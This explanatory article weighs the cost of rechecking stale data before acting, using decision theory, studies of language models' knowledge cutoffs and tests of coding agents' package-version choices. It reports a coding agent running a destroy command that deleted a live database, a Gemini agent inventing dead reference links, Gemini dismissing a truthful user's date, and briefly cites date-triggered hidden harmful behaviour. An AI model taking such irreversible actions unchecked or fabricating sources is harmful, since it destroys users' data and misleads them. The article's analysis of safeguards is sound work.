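# Should Agents Check Whether Their Data Is Stale Before Committing Resources?

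## What makes data stale, and when a check is worth its cost

Stale data is information that was correct when recorded but may no longer be. An agent, whether a person, an institution or a computer program that chooses its own actions, can guard against it with a freshness check, which means looking at the source again before acting to see whether the fact still holds. Checks take time and money, and they occasionally stop an action that would have been safe. Choosing which facts to check matters most before a commitment, which is an action that uses up resources or is hard to reverse.

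In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file", its record of what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform started building duplicates of existing infrastructure. He told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with an older one that listed the live course platform. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that Terraform had made the duplicates and could remove them most cleanly. That was true of the state file that had been replaced, but with the older one in place,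 the command deleted the platform, its database of two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups.

Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy of the database and restored it a day later. A list of what the command would delete would have included the production database, and reading it would have taken about a minute, but Grigorev says he had delegated that step to the agent too.

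### Three sources of staleness

Some knowledge is old because a model learned it in training. A language model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model keeps relying on that data for as long as it is in use. A software version that was the newest at the cutoff may be several releases behind a year later, and what the model learned about it may not include a date.

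Other facts go stale because a feed or a record lags behind its subject. A price feed stops updating, an office publishes a statistic weeks after the month it describes, or nobody corrects a database when a building changes its use. An agent's saved notes can go stale in the same way. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states. Under this definition, nobody can tell that a memory is stale by inspecting it alone, because it may still point to the document it came from after a later document has replaced that one.

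A regime change is harder to see. It is a lasting change in how the world behaves that makes rules learned from past data stop working, even when every figure is up to date. A lender may use current incomes and debts and still misjudge who will repay, because the link between income and repayment has shifted. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. To detect it, the lender has to wait for outcomes and compare them with recent predictions, because rechecking the figures would only confirm that they are correct.

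### Language models as agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It only produces text, so it needs a second program, the harness, to act. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a search, read a file or send a payment. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. At any moment the model has only its training and the text in front of it to go on, and that text may include notes from earlier sessions. Because every action passes through the harness, the harness can also block an action or hold it for a person's approval. Claude Code has settings of this kind, as Nolan notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026), though some programmers prefer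 to let the agent decide more by itself to save time.

### The decision rule

Suppose an agent is about to act on a fact and will go ahead unless a check stops it. Let

- p be the chance that the fact has changed,
- s the chance that a check reveals the change, if there is one,
- L the loss the agent avoids by finding out in time,
- f the chance that the check stops an action that would have been safe (a needless block),
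- B the benefit the agent then forgoes, and
- c the cost of checking.

The check is worth making when

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·B > c

The first term is what the check saves on average when the fact has changed, and the second is what it wastes on average when the fact still holds. If changes occur at random at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one since the last look is p = 1 − exp(−λ × age).

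For example, a fact might change once every fifty days on average (λ = 0.02 a day), and a check might cost $5, detect 90% of changes (s = 0.9) and never block a safe action (f = 0). The stakes then determine how old the fact must be before a check is worth its cost.

| Loss avoided | Chance of change above which a check pays | Age of the fact at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.56% | about 7 hours |
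| $100 | 5.6% | about 3 days |
| $20 | 28% | about 16 days |
| $6 | 93% | about 130 days |
| $5 | none | never |

Real guards sometimes block safe actions, so data must be older before a check is worthwhile. If the check wrongly stops one safe action in twenty and each such block forgoes $100, a check in the $1,000 case becomes worthwhile when the data is about 13 hours old instead of 7.

The easiest quantity to overrate is probably s. If a check reads the same stale source the agent used, it can't detect the problem, so s is zero and the check isn't worth doing however large the potential loss. For example, a coding agent that confirms a version number against an out-of-date package index doesn't learn whether that version is current.

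*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a delivery address that it stored sixty days ago and that nothing has since contradicted. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than a mistake would be. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send if it cannot. The address, its age and its source are the same in both cases, so any score computed from the memory alone would also be the same.

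This reasoning comes from the theory of the value of information, which Wang and colleagues trace to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth gathering only if it can change what the decision-maker does. Wang and colleagues show that a program would never check anything if it ignored this and scored each check by how far it lowers the expected loss of an action already chosen. Averaged over everything the check might reveal, that expected loss stays the same, so subtracting the cost of the check makes the score negative.

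The inequality above leaves out the option of declining without checking. Wang and colleagues prove that as the cost of a mistake rises, the best course can move from acting, to checking, to declining. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the fact is wrong, a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time whether the fact is true or false, and not acting costs $10. If acting on a false fact would cost less than $20, the agent should act without checking. Between $20 and $320, it should check. Above $320, it should decline, because even a confirming answer leaves about a 2.7% chance that the fact is false, so acting on that answer would either save too little to justify the $1 check or be worse than declining. A perfect check would remove the upper limit, provided it cost less than $8. But an agent with a mediocre check and a great deal to lose may do best to decline or hand the decision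 to someone with a better source.

The value of a check also depends on how sure the agent already is. In *ERRAND* (2026), Wu, Ding and Huang treat each recheck as a step that the agent could have used for its task. A check can stop the agent from relying on a fact that has changed, or let it resume using a fact that it had dropped but that still holds. The value of checking is the smaller of these two expected gains, so it is highest at an intermediate level of doubt and zero when the agent is certain either way. An agent that is almost certain a fact has changed should stop relying on it without checking.

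### How fast facts change

The formula for p comes from work on search engines, which keep copies of web pages whose owners change them without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), modelled the changes as a Poisson process, in which changes occur independently at a fixed average rate. To test the model, they fetched about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes followed the exponential curve that the model predicts. They noted that their data left some cases unsettled, because a daily visit misses most of the changes to a fast-moving page, four months is too short for pages that hardly ever change, and some pages may change on a timetable.

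Timetables matter a good deal outside the web. If an official statistic is due for an update on Friday morning, the old figure is almost certainly still current on Thursday and almost certainly out of date by Friday noon, so a constant rate of change describes neither day well. Where a constant rate fits, it varies widely between kinds of fact. In its instructions to human raters, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which may need fetching again every few seconds or minutes, with a list of United Nations members, which might be good for a year.

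Facts can also change back, as when a closed road reopens and a record that still lists it as open becomes right again. In Wu and colleagues' model, which allows for this, the chance that an unchecked fact is wrong levels off below 1, at λ/(λ + μ), where λ is the rate at which facts change and μ is the rate at which they change back. They also found that a fact's age can be a poor guide to whether it is stale. Methods that discounted each fact by a fixed half-life did badly when changes in the simulated world no longer followed the calendar. The performance of their own scheduler held steady, partly because it also learned from what the agent's ordinary work revealed.

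Cho and Garcia-Molina were surprised to find that a search engine should sometimes ignore the pages that change most often. Suppose it keeps copies of five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and can make five visits a day in all. To keep as many copies current as possible, it should visit each of the first four pages between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never visit the fifth. A fresh copy of the fifth page goes out of date so quickly that the visit is more useful elsewhere.

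Unlike a search engine, an agent about to act knows when it will use a fact and can check it just beforehand. The fact can still change during the check-to-use gap, the time between reading it and acting on it. For the fact in the worked example, which changes about every fifty days, the chance of a change during a ten-minute gap is about one in seven thousand. For a price that moves every ten seconds on average, the chance during a five-second gap is 39%, so even an accurate, prompt check will often leave the agent acting on an old price.

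### Irreversible acts and the value of waiting

If an agent can undo an action, the loss L from a stale fact is roughly the time and resources needed to undo it plus any harm done in the meantime; otherwise, L is the whole damage. An irreversible action also prevents the agent from using what it learns later to change course, an effect the inequality does not include.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974 for decisions about wild land, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A planner can preserve a tract of land or develop it, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what either use will be worth in the second period, but everyone will know when that period starts. Developing now settles the use of the land for both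 periods, while preserving it lets the planner choose again with better knowledge. Fisher admits that he and generations of cost-benefit analysts had replaced the unknown future benefits with today's averages, which ignores the value of choosing later and so undervalues preservation. This method never overvalues preservation, because choosing the better use after learning the facts is never worth less, on average, than choosing before. Economists call the difference in value between choosing after and choosing before quasi-option value.

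Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, cannot be resold, and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will go to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, a gain of $300, which is enough to justify building under the usual textbook rule. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen raises the average gain to $386 in today's money. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86, which a firm gives up by building today.

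These effects can be anywhere from modest to large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, for reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

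Waiting also has drawbacks. In Pindyck's example, the firm loses a year's sales by waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price, so the firm should build at once. A competitor may also enter the market first, or a lease may run out. The OECD chapter raises the harder case of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that society could not recover but allows warming that it could not reverse. Delay has no value if it brings no new information, as when someone waits a week and then consults the same outdated record.

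A freshness check takes far less time than the delays these economists had in mind, and it has a good chance of revealing something. Grigorev's agent, for example, could have quickly found out what the state file contained. The theory still suggests including the cost of delay in c, and for a trader whose price may vanish in a second, that cost can exceed everything else.

### Three answers

The simplest rule is to always check before an irreversible action. It is appealing because p and L are guesses, and the guesses are least reliable for rare disasters. An agent that had estimated the chance that the state file was the wrong one would presumably have put it near zero. A fixed rule needs no estimate, and anyone can tell afterwards whether the agent followed it. Grigorev adopted a strict version and now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

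The rule needs a definition of "irreversible", which is hard to pin down. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that the idea remains poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. A broad definition would make the rule cover every email, while a narrow one might have excluded Grigorev's database, which was eventually recovered. Checking too often can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. Wang and colleagues had an agent check before every action that changed something in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, on tasks where some of the agent's memories had gone stale. The checks cut the rate of harmful actions from 19% to 6%, but the agent completed only 11% of its tasks, against 35.5% with no checks. In a second simulation, ToolSandbox, 24% of cases still ended in harm under the same approach, because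 some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong answers. A defender of the rule could fairly reply that it was meant only for actions that cannot be undone.

Others would follow the inequality and check only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. There is good evidence for this from simulations. In AppWorld, Wang and colleagues' selective method had a harm rate of 8%, close to that of constant checking, at well under half the checking cost. The agent completed 28% of its tasks. In ToolSandbox, the method let no harmful action through, but the agent acted in only 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues ran a small language model for 2,000 steps in a scripted world where paths closed and prices moved without announcement. Without rechecking, the agent succeeded on 86% of the steps that relied on a stored fact when the fact was still true, and on 6% when it had changed. An agent that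 rechecked whenever it had a doubt, with no budget limit, used 71% of its steps on checks and did worse than one that made a few well-chosen checks under a tight budget.

These results depend on knowing the loss from each mistake. A simulation provides that figure, but elsewhere a person has to specify it. Wang and colleagues concede that their harm figures leave out damage to reputation and delayed effects, and that a badly set loss "silently moves the boundary between proceeding and declining". If an agent understates the loss, L, it will skip the check because its calculation wrongly shows that checking isn't worthwhile.

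The remaining option is for the surrounding system to do the check instead of relying on the agent's judgement. An agent working from stale data often has no sign that anything is wrong, so it may be unable to estimate p. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which language models that audited their own knowledge approved too much of it. A harness or a database can apply its test regardless of how confident the model is, and it can act later than the agent can. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) notes that information may be fresh when an agent decides but stale when the decision takes effect. It proposes that the system record what each decision depends on, send relevant news to that decision until the deadline for revising it, and retest the decision by checking when each change comes into force. In the paper's tests on artificial streams of decisions, fresh information at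 the moment of deciding did not protect decisions that later events overturned.

Grigorev's case lends this view some support. The OECD's record of the incident, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), attributes it to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards. Grigorev's repairs included deletion protection, a setting in Amazon's cloud that blocks deletion of a database until someone switches the setting off. But a system can only test what its designers thought to connect to the action, and deletion protection does not check whether a state file is current. It blocks wanted deletions as well as unwanted ones, and Grigorev points out that anyone with the right command can remove it. Sending new information to a pending decision can also do harm. In the tests of *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, misleading items reduced the number of correct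 decisions, and reduced it more where the model's judgement was weak. Designers who move the check into the harness must still choose between testing every irreversible action and testing only those where the expected gain outweighs the burden of testing.

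## Gemini 3 and the date: whether models know where their knowledge ends

In November 2025, the day before Google unveiled its language model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early copy of it that the year was 2025. The model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", Karpathy wrote on X, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. He kept offering proof, and it kept suggesting that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at the time. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

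To judge how old a remembered fact is, an agent needs today's date and its knowledge cutoff. Gemini used its cutoff as today's date. The chance that a fact has changed, p, grows with the fact's age. For example, if a job changes hands every two years on average, there is a 39% chance that someone new holds it a year after the cutoff. A model that makes Gemini's mistake puts the fact's age at zero, which makes p zero, so no check appears worthwhile.

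### Why a model is unsure of its own cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so training text has little about the last months before a cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted the years mentioned in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer publishes that text. The text ran to the end of 2023, but the most common year in phrases such as "In 2015" was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. When the researchers asked models from these stages for the current year, the average answers fell between 2011 and 2016.

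A model can be wrong about major events that its training data covers only thinly. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic had to tell Claude 4.6 in its standing instructions that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025. Otherwise the model would deny it, partly because it had learned so much about his false claim to have won in 2020. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's training data ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

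Training also has several stages, and their data can end at different times. Developers first pre-train a model on general text, then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant. After fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave 2023 as the current year however the question was worded, and 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the smaller model eight times, each time shifting every year in the examples by a fixed number. The model's answer shifted by the same amount, to within a year, even when the target was 2223. The year a model gives as current can therefore come from the years in its fine-tuning examples. If a developer reuses old conversations, a new model may well give an old date.

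The cutoff a company publishes is usually a single month, and it describes the model's training data, which may differ from what the model can recall.

### Measuring the boundary from outside

Researchers can locate where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated events and finding the date after which its answers fail. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven for each week. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024 and dropped one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo. The same model also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores closely matched those of two human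 annotators.

The researchers put the marks in order of event date and ran an algorithm called PELT, which splits the sequence into stretches with different averages. In the usual version for detecting a change in an average, it chooses the dividing dates that minimise

(sum of squared distances between each mark and the average of its stretch) + β × (number of dividing dates)

The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a boundary after every lucky guess. These are the results for six of the models.

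| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
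| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between its two drops, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to separate phases of training. But models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Harder questions from that month on, or a change in the text available to every developer, would explain this shared drop at least as well. The scores also don't distinguish a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events from one that knows nothing about them, so the researchers counted refusals separately.

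Those counts matter for an agent because a refusal at least signals that it needs to look something up. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its last drop, while GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% and got most of the rest wrong.

For about 20 of the 34 models with a measurable boundary, the stated cutoff was earlier than the last drop, in several cases by more than a year. If an agent knows today's date, a cutoff that is too early is the safer mistake, because it makes the agent's knowledge seem older than it is and so makes checking more likely. A cutoff that is too late makes the knowledge seem newer than it is, so the agent is less likely to check.

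### Knowing and claiming to know

A model might misstate its cutoff and still recognise, fact by fact, what it doesn't know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, because financial researchers rely on it. These researchers often test a model's forecasting with a backtest, in which the model predicts past events and they compare its predictions with what happened. A backtest is worthless if the model already remembers the outcomes.

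The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Each fact went through three tasks:

- In the first, the model picked the correct value from a short list. For inflation in June 2023, the choices were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
- In the second, every value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing. One version of the question asked the model to recall the value, and another asked it to predict it.
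- The third repeated the prediction question but told the model to assume that it was the last day of the month before.

To measure knowledge, they excluded the figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

GPT-5 got 76% of these right, but said it knew only 38% of the full set. Its denials were unreliable. Among facts from before its measured boundary that it said it did not know, it still chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts from after the boundary. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which fell from 76% to 75%. A researcher who relied on that instruction to exclude later knowledge would have counted remembered outcomes as forecasts.

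Two small Qwen models erred the other way, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring 36% and 37%.

Some of GPT-5's gap may come from how it interprets "know". Someone who vaguely remembers a share closing in the mid-fifties could fairly say they don't know the price, and still pick $55.51 from a list of four. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. On share prices, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. On interest-rate decisions, which have only three possible answers, it claimed to know about as often as it was right.

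The study also suggests that a model may not have a single cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on these financial facts fell to the level of guessing for dates after mid-2021, more than two years before the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues found with news questions. Models probably remember monthly statistics less well than headlines, so the cutoff depends on the subject. Llama still claimed to know such figures for dates up to early 2023.

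For an agent about to act, it is mostly harmless to deny knowing something from before its knowledge boundary. Claiming to know something from after the boundary is the dangerous error, and the larger models did well at avoiding it. GPT-5 disclaimed all 231 facts from after its boundary, GPT-4o disclaimed 97% of its later facts and DeepSeek-V3.2 96%, though Llama disclaimed only 78%. But each question included a month, which the model could compare with its own idea of where its knowledge ended. A request to email a company's chief executive includes no month, and nothing warns the model that the name it remembers may be out of date.

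### Outdated facts and signals inside the model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found that a model's confidence helps very little in detecting outdated answers. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds (heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners), using records of the day each holder started and left. They put the questions to six small open models, which anyone can download and inspect, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

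The researchers scored each detection method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen outdated fact above a randomly chosen current one, where random guessing scores 0.5. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on internal signs of truth and uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. When the researchers flagged the answers a model was least certain about, they missed 55% of the outdated ones. Models gave 31% of outdated answers with more confidence than the typical correct answer. This makes sense, because the model is correctly recalling something that used to be true.

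A probe did much better. It is a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers passing through one layer of the model. The researchers trained it on facts they knew had changed or stayed the same, and it reached 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen. Early versions did even better, partly because they relied on the tendency of questions about recent years to involve changed facts, so the researchers restricted the final test to years after each model's cutoff.

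A probe can find outdated facts in a model even though no model contains news from after its training. The researchers' experiments suggest that the signal reflects how strongly other possible holders compete with the chosen answer. When they gave pairs of models identical questions where the holder had changed between the two cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. A simpler signal could produce part of that result, though, since a question about 2023 may fall after one model's training and within the other's.

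The models themselves made little use of the signal. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of answers from two other models. An outside program could read the signal and trigger a search, but it would need access to the model's internals and a new probe for each model. The study also tested four kinds of fact that people expect to change, and the probe might do worse on a building's use or a software setting.

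### Telling the model the date

A simpler remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this changes what a model says about the year more easily than how it uses language. They fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on examples whose system prompt gave the current year, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model reported the supplied year 94.6% of the time.

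They also looked at the model's verb tenses. A model continuing "In 1960 there" will usually write "was", and for a distant future year it will write "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms become more likely than past ones. In 13 models without fine-tuning, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. In the model with the new system prompt, the implied year matched the supplied year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen 3.5 27B had the highest match rate of the larger models, at 53%, even though it reported the supplied year correctly every time. Editing the model's internal links between years and tenses could change its grammar but hardly changed the year it stated.

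Most of those 351 years were absurd, whereas real system prompts usually give a date within a year or two of the training data. When the researchers told the small model that it was 2029, its grammar shifted to 2029, but when they told it that it was 2041, its grammar shifted only to 2024. They measured only the model's wording, so it is unclear whether the grammatical year affects a decision to search.

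Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5 (2026) includes the current date and time and gives the end of January 2026 as the date after which the model's knowledge is unreliable. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without a search, and should suggest a search where its knowledge might be out of date. These instructions correct Gemini's mistake, and the two dates let the model work out how old its knowledge is.

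Many agents never receive such a prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that these instructions apply to its own apps but not to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic also publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders can't see the instructions Claude gets when it can search. Similarly, in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

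A model that knows the date also doesn't know what has happened since its cutoff. Anthropic adds some events to its system prompts by hand. In June 2026 it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of US export controls, and it later added a notice to a system prompt explaining that Claude knew of these events only from that notice. Willison records that the prompt for Claude Opus 5 also instructs the model to look for newer information when it can search. By November, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (2026) had to list Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which are newer than Opus 5. Nobody could write such notices for every fact an agent might use.

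A system prompt can also go stale. Google's templates for Gemini 3 Flash, as the website Tabbit reproduces them, include the line "Remember it is 2026 this year." Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year. Anyone who pastes the line in unchanged will give the model the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

### When doubting the date is reasonable

Gemini's suspicion of Karpathy was reasonable, even though he was telling the truth. A model without search cannot verify what a user types, and researchers regularly give models false dates. Qian and colleagues did so once for each of their 2,226 facts, and van Adrichem and colleagues supplied years as distant as 1900 and 2250. Believing every date is also risky. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which an attacker can trigger hidden harmful behaviour by changing what year a model thinks it is. So a model that has seen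 many invented scenarios may be right to treat a surprising date as another one.

This is a reason to doubt the date a user gives, but not to be confident that the year is 2024. Developers release models months after the training data ends, and people then use them for a year or more. So even without being told the date, a model's best guess should be that a good deal of time has passed since its cutoff. Gemini could reasonably have answered that it was probably later than 2024 and that it couldn't confirm the year.

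Even a model that strongly doubts the user's date should often check. Suppose it assigns only a 10% probability to the user's claim that a year has passed since its cutoff, and otherwise assumes that no time has passed. For the job that changes hands every two years, the probability of a change, p, is then about 4%. A check that costs $5 and detects 90% of changes is worth making whenever a mistake would cost more than about $141.

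The doubt becomes harmful when the model dismisses search results as fabricated, because the search is then useless. A model that mistakes a real task for a test might also treat its mistakes as harmless. Karpathy's Gemini accepted its search results, which was sensible because a user can't forge them as easily as a message.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it has learned, and suggests telling it to treat the supplied text as the only trusted source. An agent given that instruction should accept the right date, but it would also accept an outdated document.

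### From self-knowledge to a search

These studies can't establish that models with poor knowledge of their own cutoffs will act on stale data, because neither study gave a model the chance to look something up. Qian and colleagues told the models not to use tools, and Pęzik and colleagues told them to write "I don't know" if they had no answer.

A model can be wrong about its cutoff and still search when it should, because it can follow a rule such as "always look up prices", or the harness can run the search itself. But if the model has the wrong date, it may add last year's date to its query and find last year's pages. This is presumably why the Gemini 3 Flash template includes an instruction to use the supplied date when writing search queries.

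A model can also state its cutoff correctly and still fail to check whether its information is out of date. Llama 3.1 70B gave its cutoff as December 2023, the same date that its developer, Meta, gives. Pęzik and colleagues asked it indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The level was the limit that the European Union had set in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American standards and didn't mention that they might have changed. The question didn't mention a date, so to see that its cutoff mattered, the model would have had to recognise that safety limits get revised.

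The product around a model can matter as much as the model. In another post on Google's forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking a Gemini coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link the user checked was dead because the agent had made them up. It explained that it thought 2026 was still in the future. The user then asked Gemini's consumer app, which supplied several current links that worked.

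Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore a weak test of whether it will check for stale data. A better test would give the model a search tool and tasks that mention no dates, in which some facts have changed since training, and count how often it searches before acting. The test should also include facts that haven't changed, because otherwise a model that searches for everything would get a perfect score.

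## Coding agents that choose software versions from memory

Choosing a software version is a good test of whether an agent checks what it remembers, because new versions keep appearing and the agent can usually look up the latest one in seconds. Most programs rely on packages of code that other people wrote, such as NumPy, which does numerical calculations in Python. A project lists the packages it needs, called its dependencies, in a manifest file, often with a version number for each. A program called a package manager then downloads them from a registry, a public store of released versions. People keep finding security flaws in released code, and maintainers usually fix a flaw by publishing a new version. The flawed version typically stays in the registry, and attackers can learn what to look for from the notice announcing the fix. An agent that writes an old version number from memory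 may therefore install a flaw that the maintainers fixed long ago.

### How often agents choose an old version

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 small programming tasks, ten for each of six software ecosystems. Five were the package systems PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript), Maven (Java), Cargo (Rust) and Go modules. The sixth was GitHub Actions, ready-made steps for automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task described a feature that a popular package would help with, but did not mention packages or versions. For example, one asked for a Python project to do heavy matrix calculations, which an agent would probably build on NumPy.

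The agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each attempted every task three times without help and three times with YUL, a program that checks version numbers, for 720 runs in all. The researchers called a version stale if the manifest ruled out the latest release as of 2 October 2026. They excluded runs in which the agent never declared the expected package. Without YUL, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of the remaining 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

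| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of ecosystems. Without GitHub Actions, Opus's rate falls to 10% and DeepSeek's to 22%. The repetitions added little new information. Opus had 14 stale runs in each of the three rounds, so the sample is closer to 60 independent trials than to 180.

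Most of the difference between ecosystems comes from their tools. For npm, PyPI, Cargo and Go, an agent can run a command such as "npm install react", which finds the latest release and records it in the manifest. The agents usually did this, but in the stale Cargo runs they typed a version number themselves. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For example, they asked for version 4 of checkout, a common action, when the latest release was 7.0.1.

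With Maven, the agent has to look up the version itself. Opus checked Maven's registry in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly for a single package, and typed other version numbers from memory. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of JUnit, a testing tool, when 6.1.3 was the latest.

A low rate of stale versions therefore doesn't show that a model realised its knowledge was old, because an agent that habitually runs the install command checks freshness without deciding to. The habit may depend on the model or the wording of the task. In a smaller trial in July 2026, CHAINS, the research project that developed YUL, found that Claude Code wrote outdated version numbers in four of ten Python tasks. Neither agent did so in the later study's Python runs.

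Looking up the version did not always help. DeepSeek twice queried a Maven search service whose outdated index listed old releases of two packages as the newest. An agent can avoid this problem by querying the registry directly, as Opus did.

In another run, DeepSeek looked up the latest release of a package for connecting to MySQL databases and found version 26.7.0, but chose version 9.7.0 "for predictability". The newer release was the first under a new numbering scheme, so DeepSeek may have thought the jump from 9 to 26 was a mistake. It could have checked the release notes.

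### How YUL blocks a stale version

Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot look for outdated dependencies and propose updates, but only after a developer has uploaded the code. By then, the agent has built and run the project with the old version. YUL checks earlier, using a hook, which is a program that the harness runs every time it reaches a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. The hook can allow the call or block it. If it blocks the call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result.

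Sharma and colleagues illustrate the process with a Python project:

1. A developer gives the agent a task. The agent tries to write a manifest that asks for NumPy 1.26.4, any version of the data-analysis package pandas below 3, and a package called numpyfast.
2. YUL intercepts the manifest before it reaches the disk and extracts the three dependencies.
3. YUL looks each of them up in PyPI. The latest NumPy is 2.5.4, the latest pandas is 3.0.6, and numpyfast does not exist.
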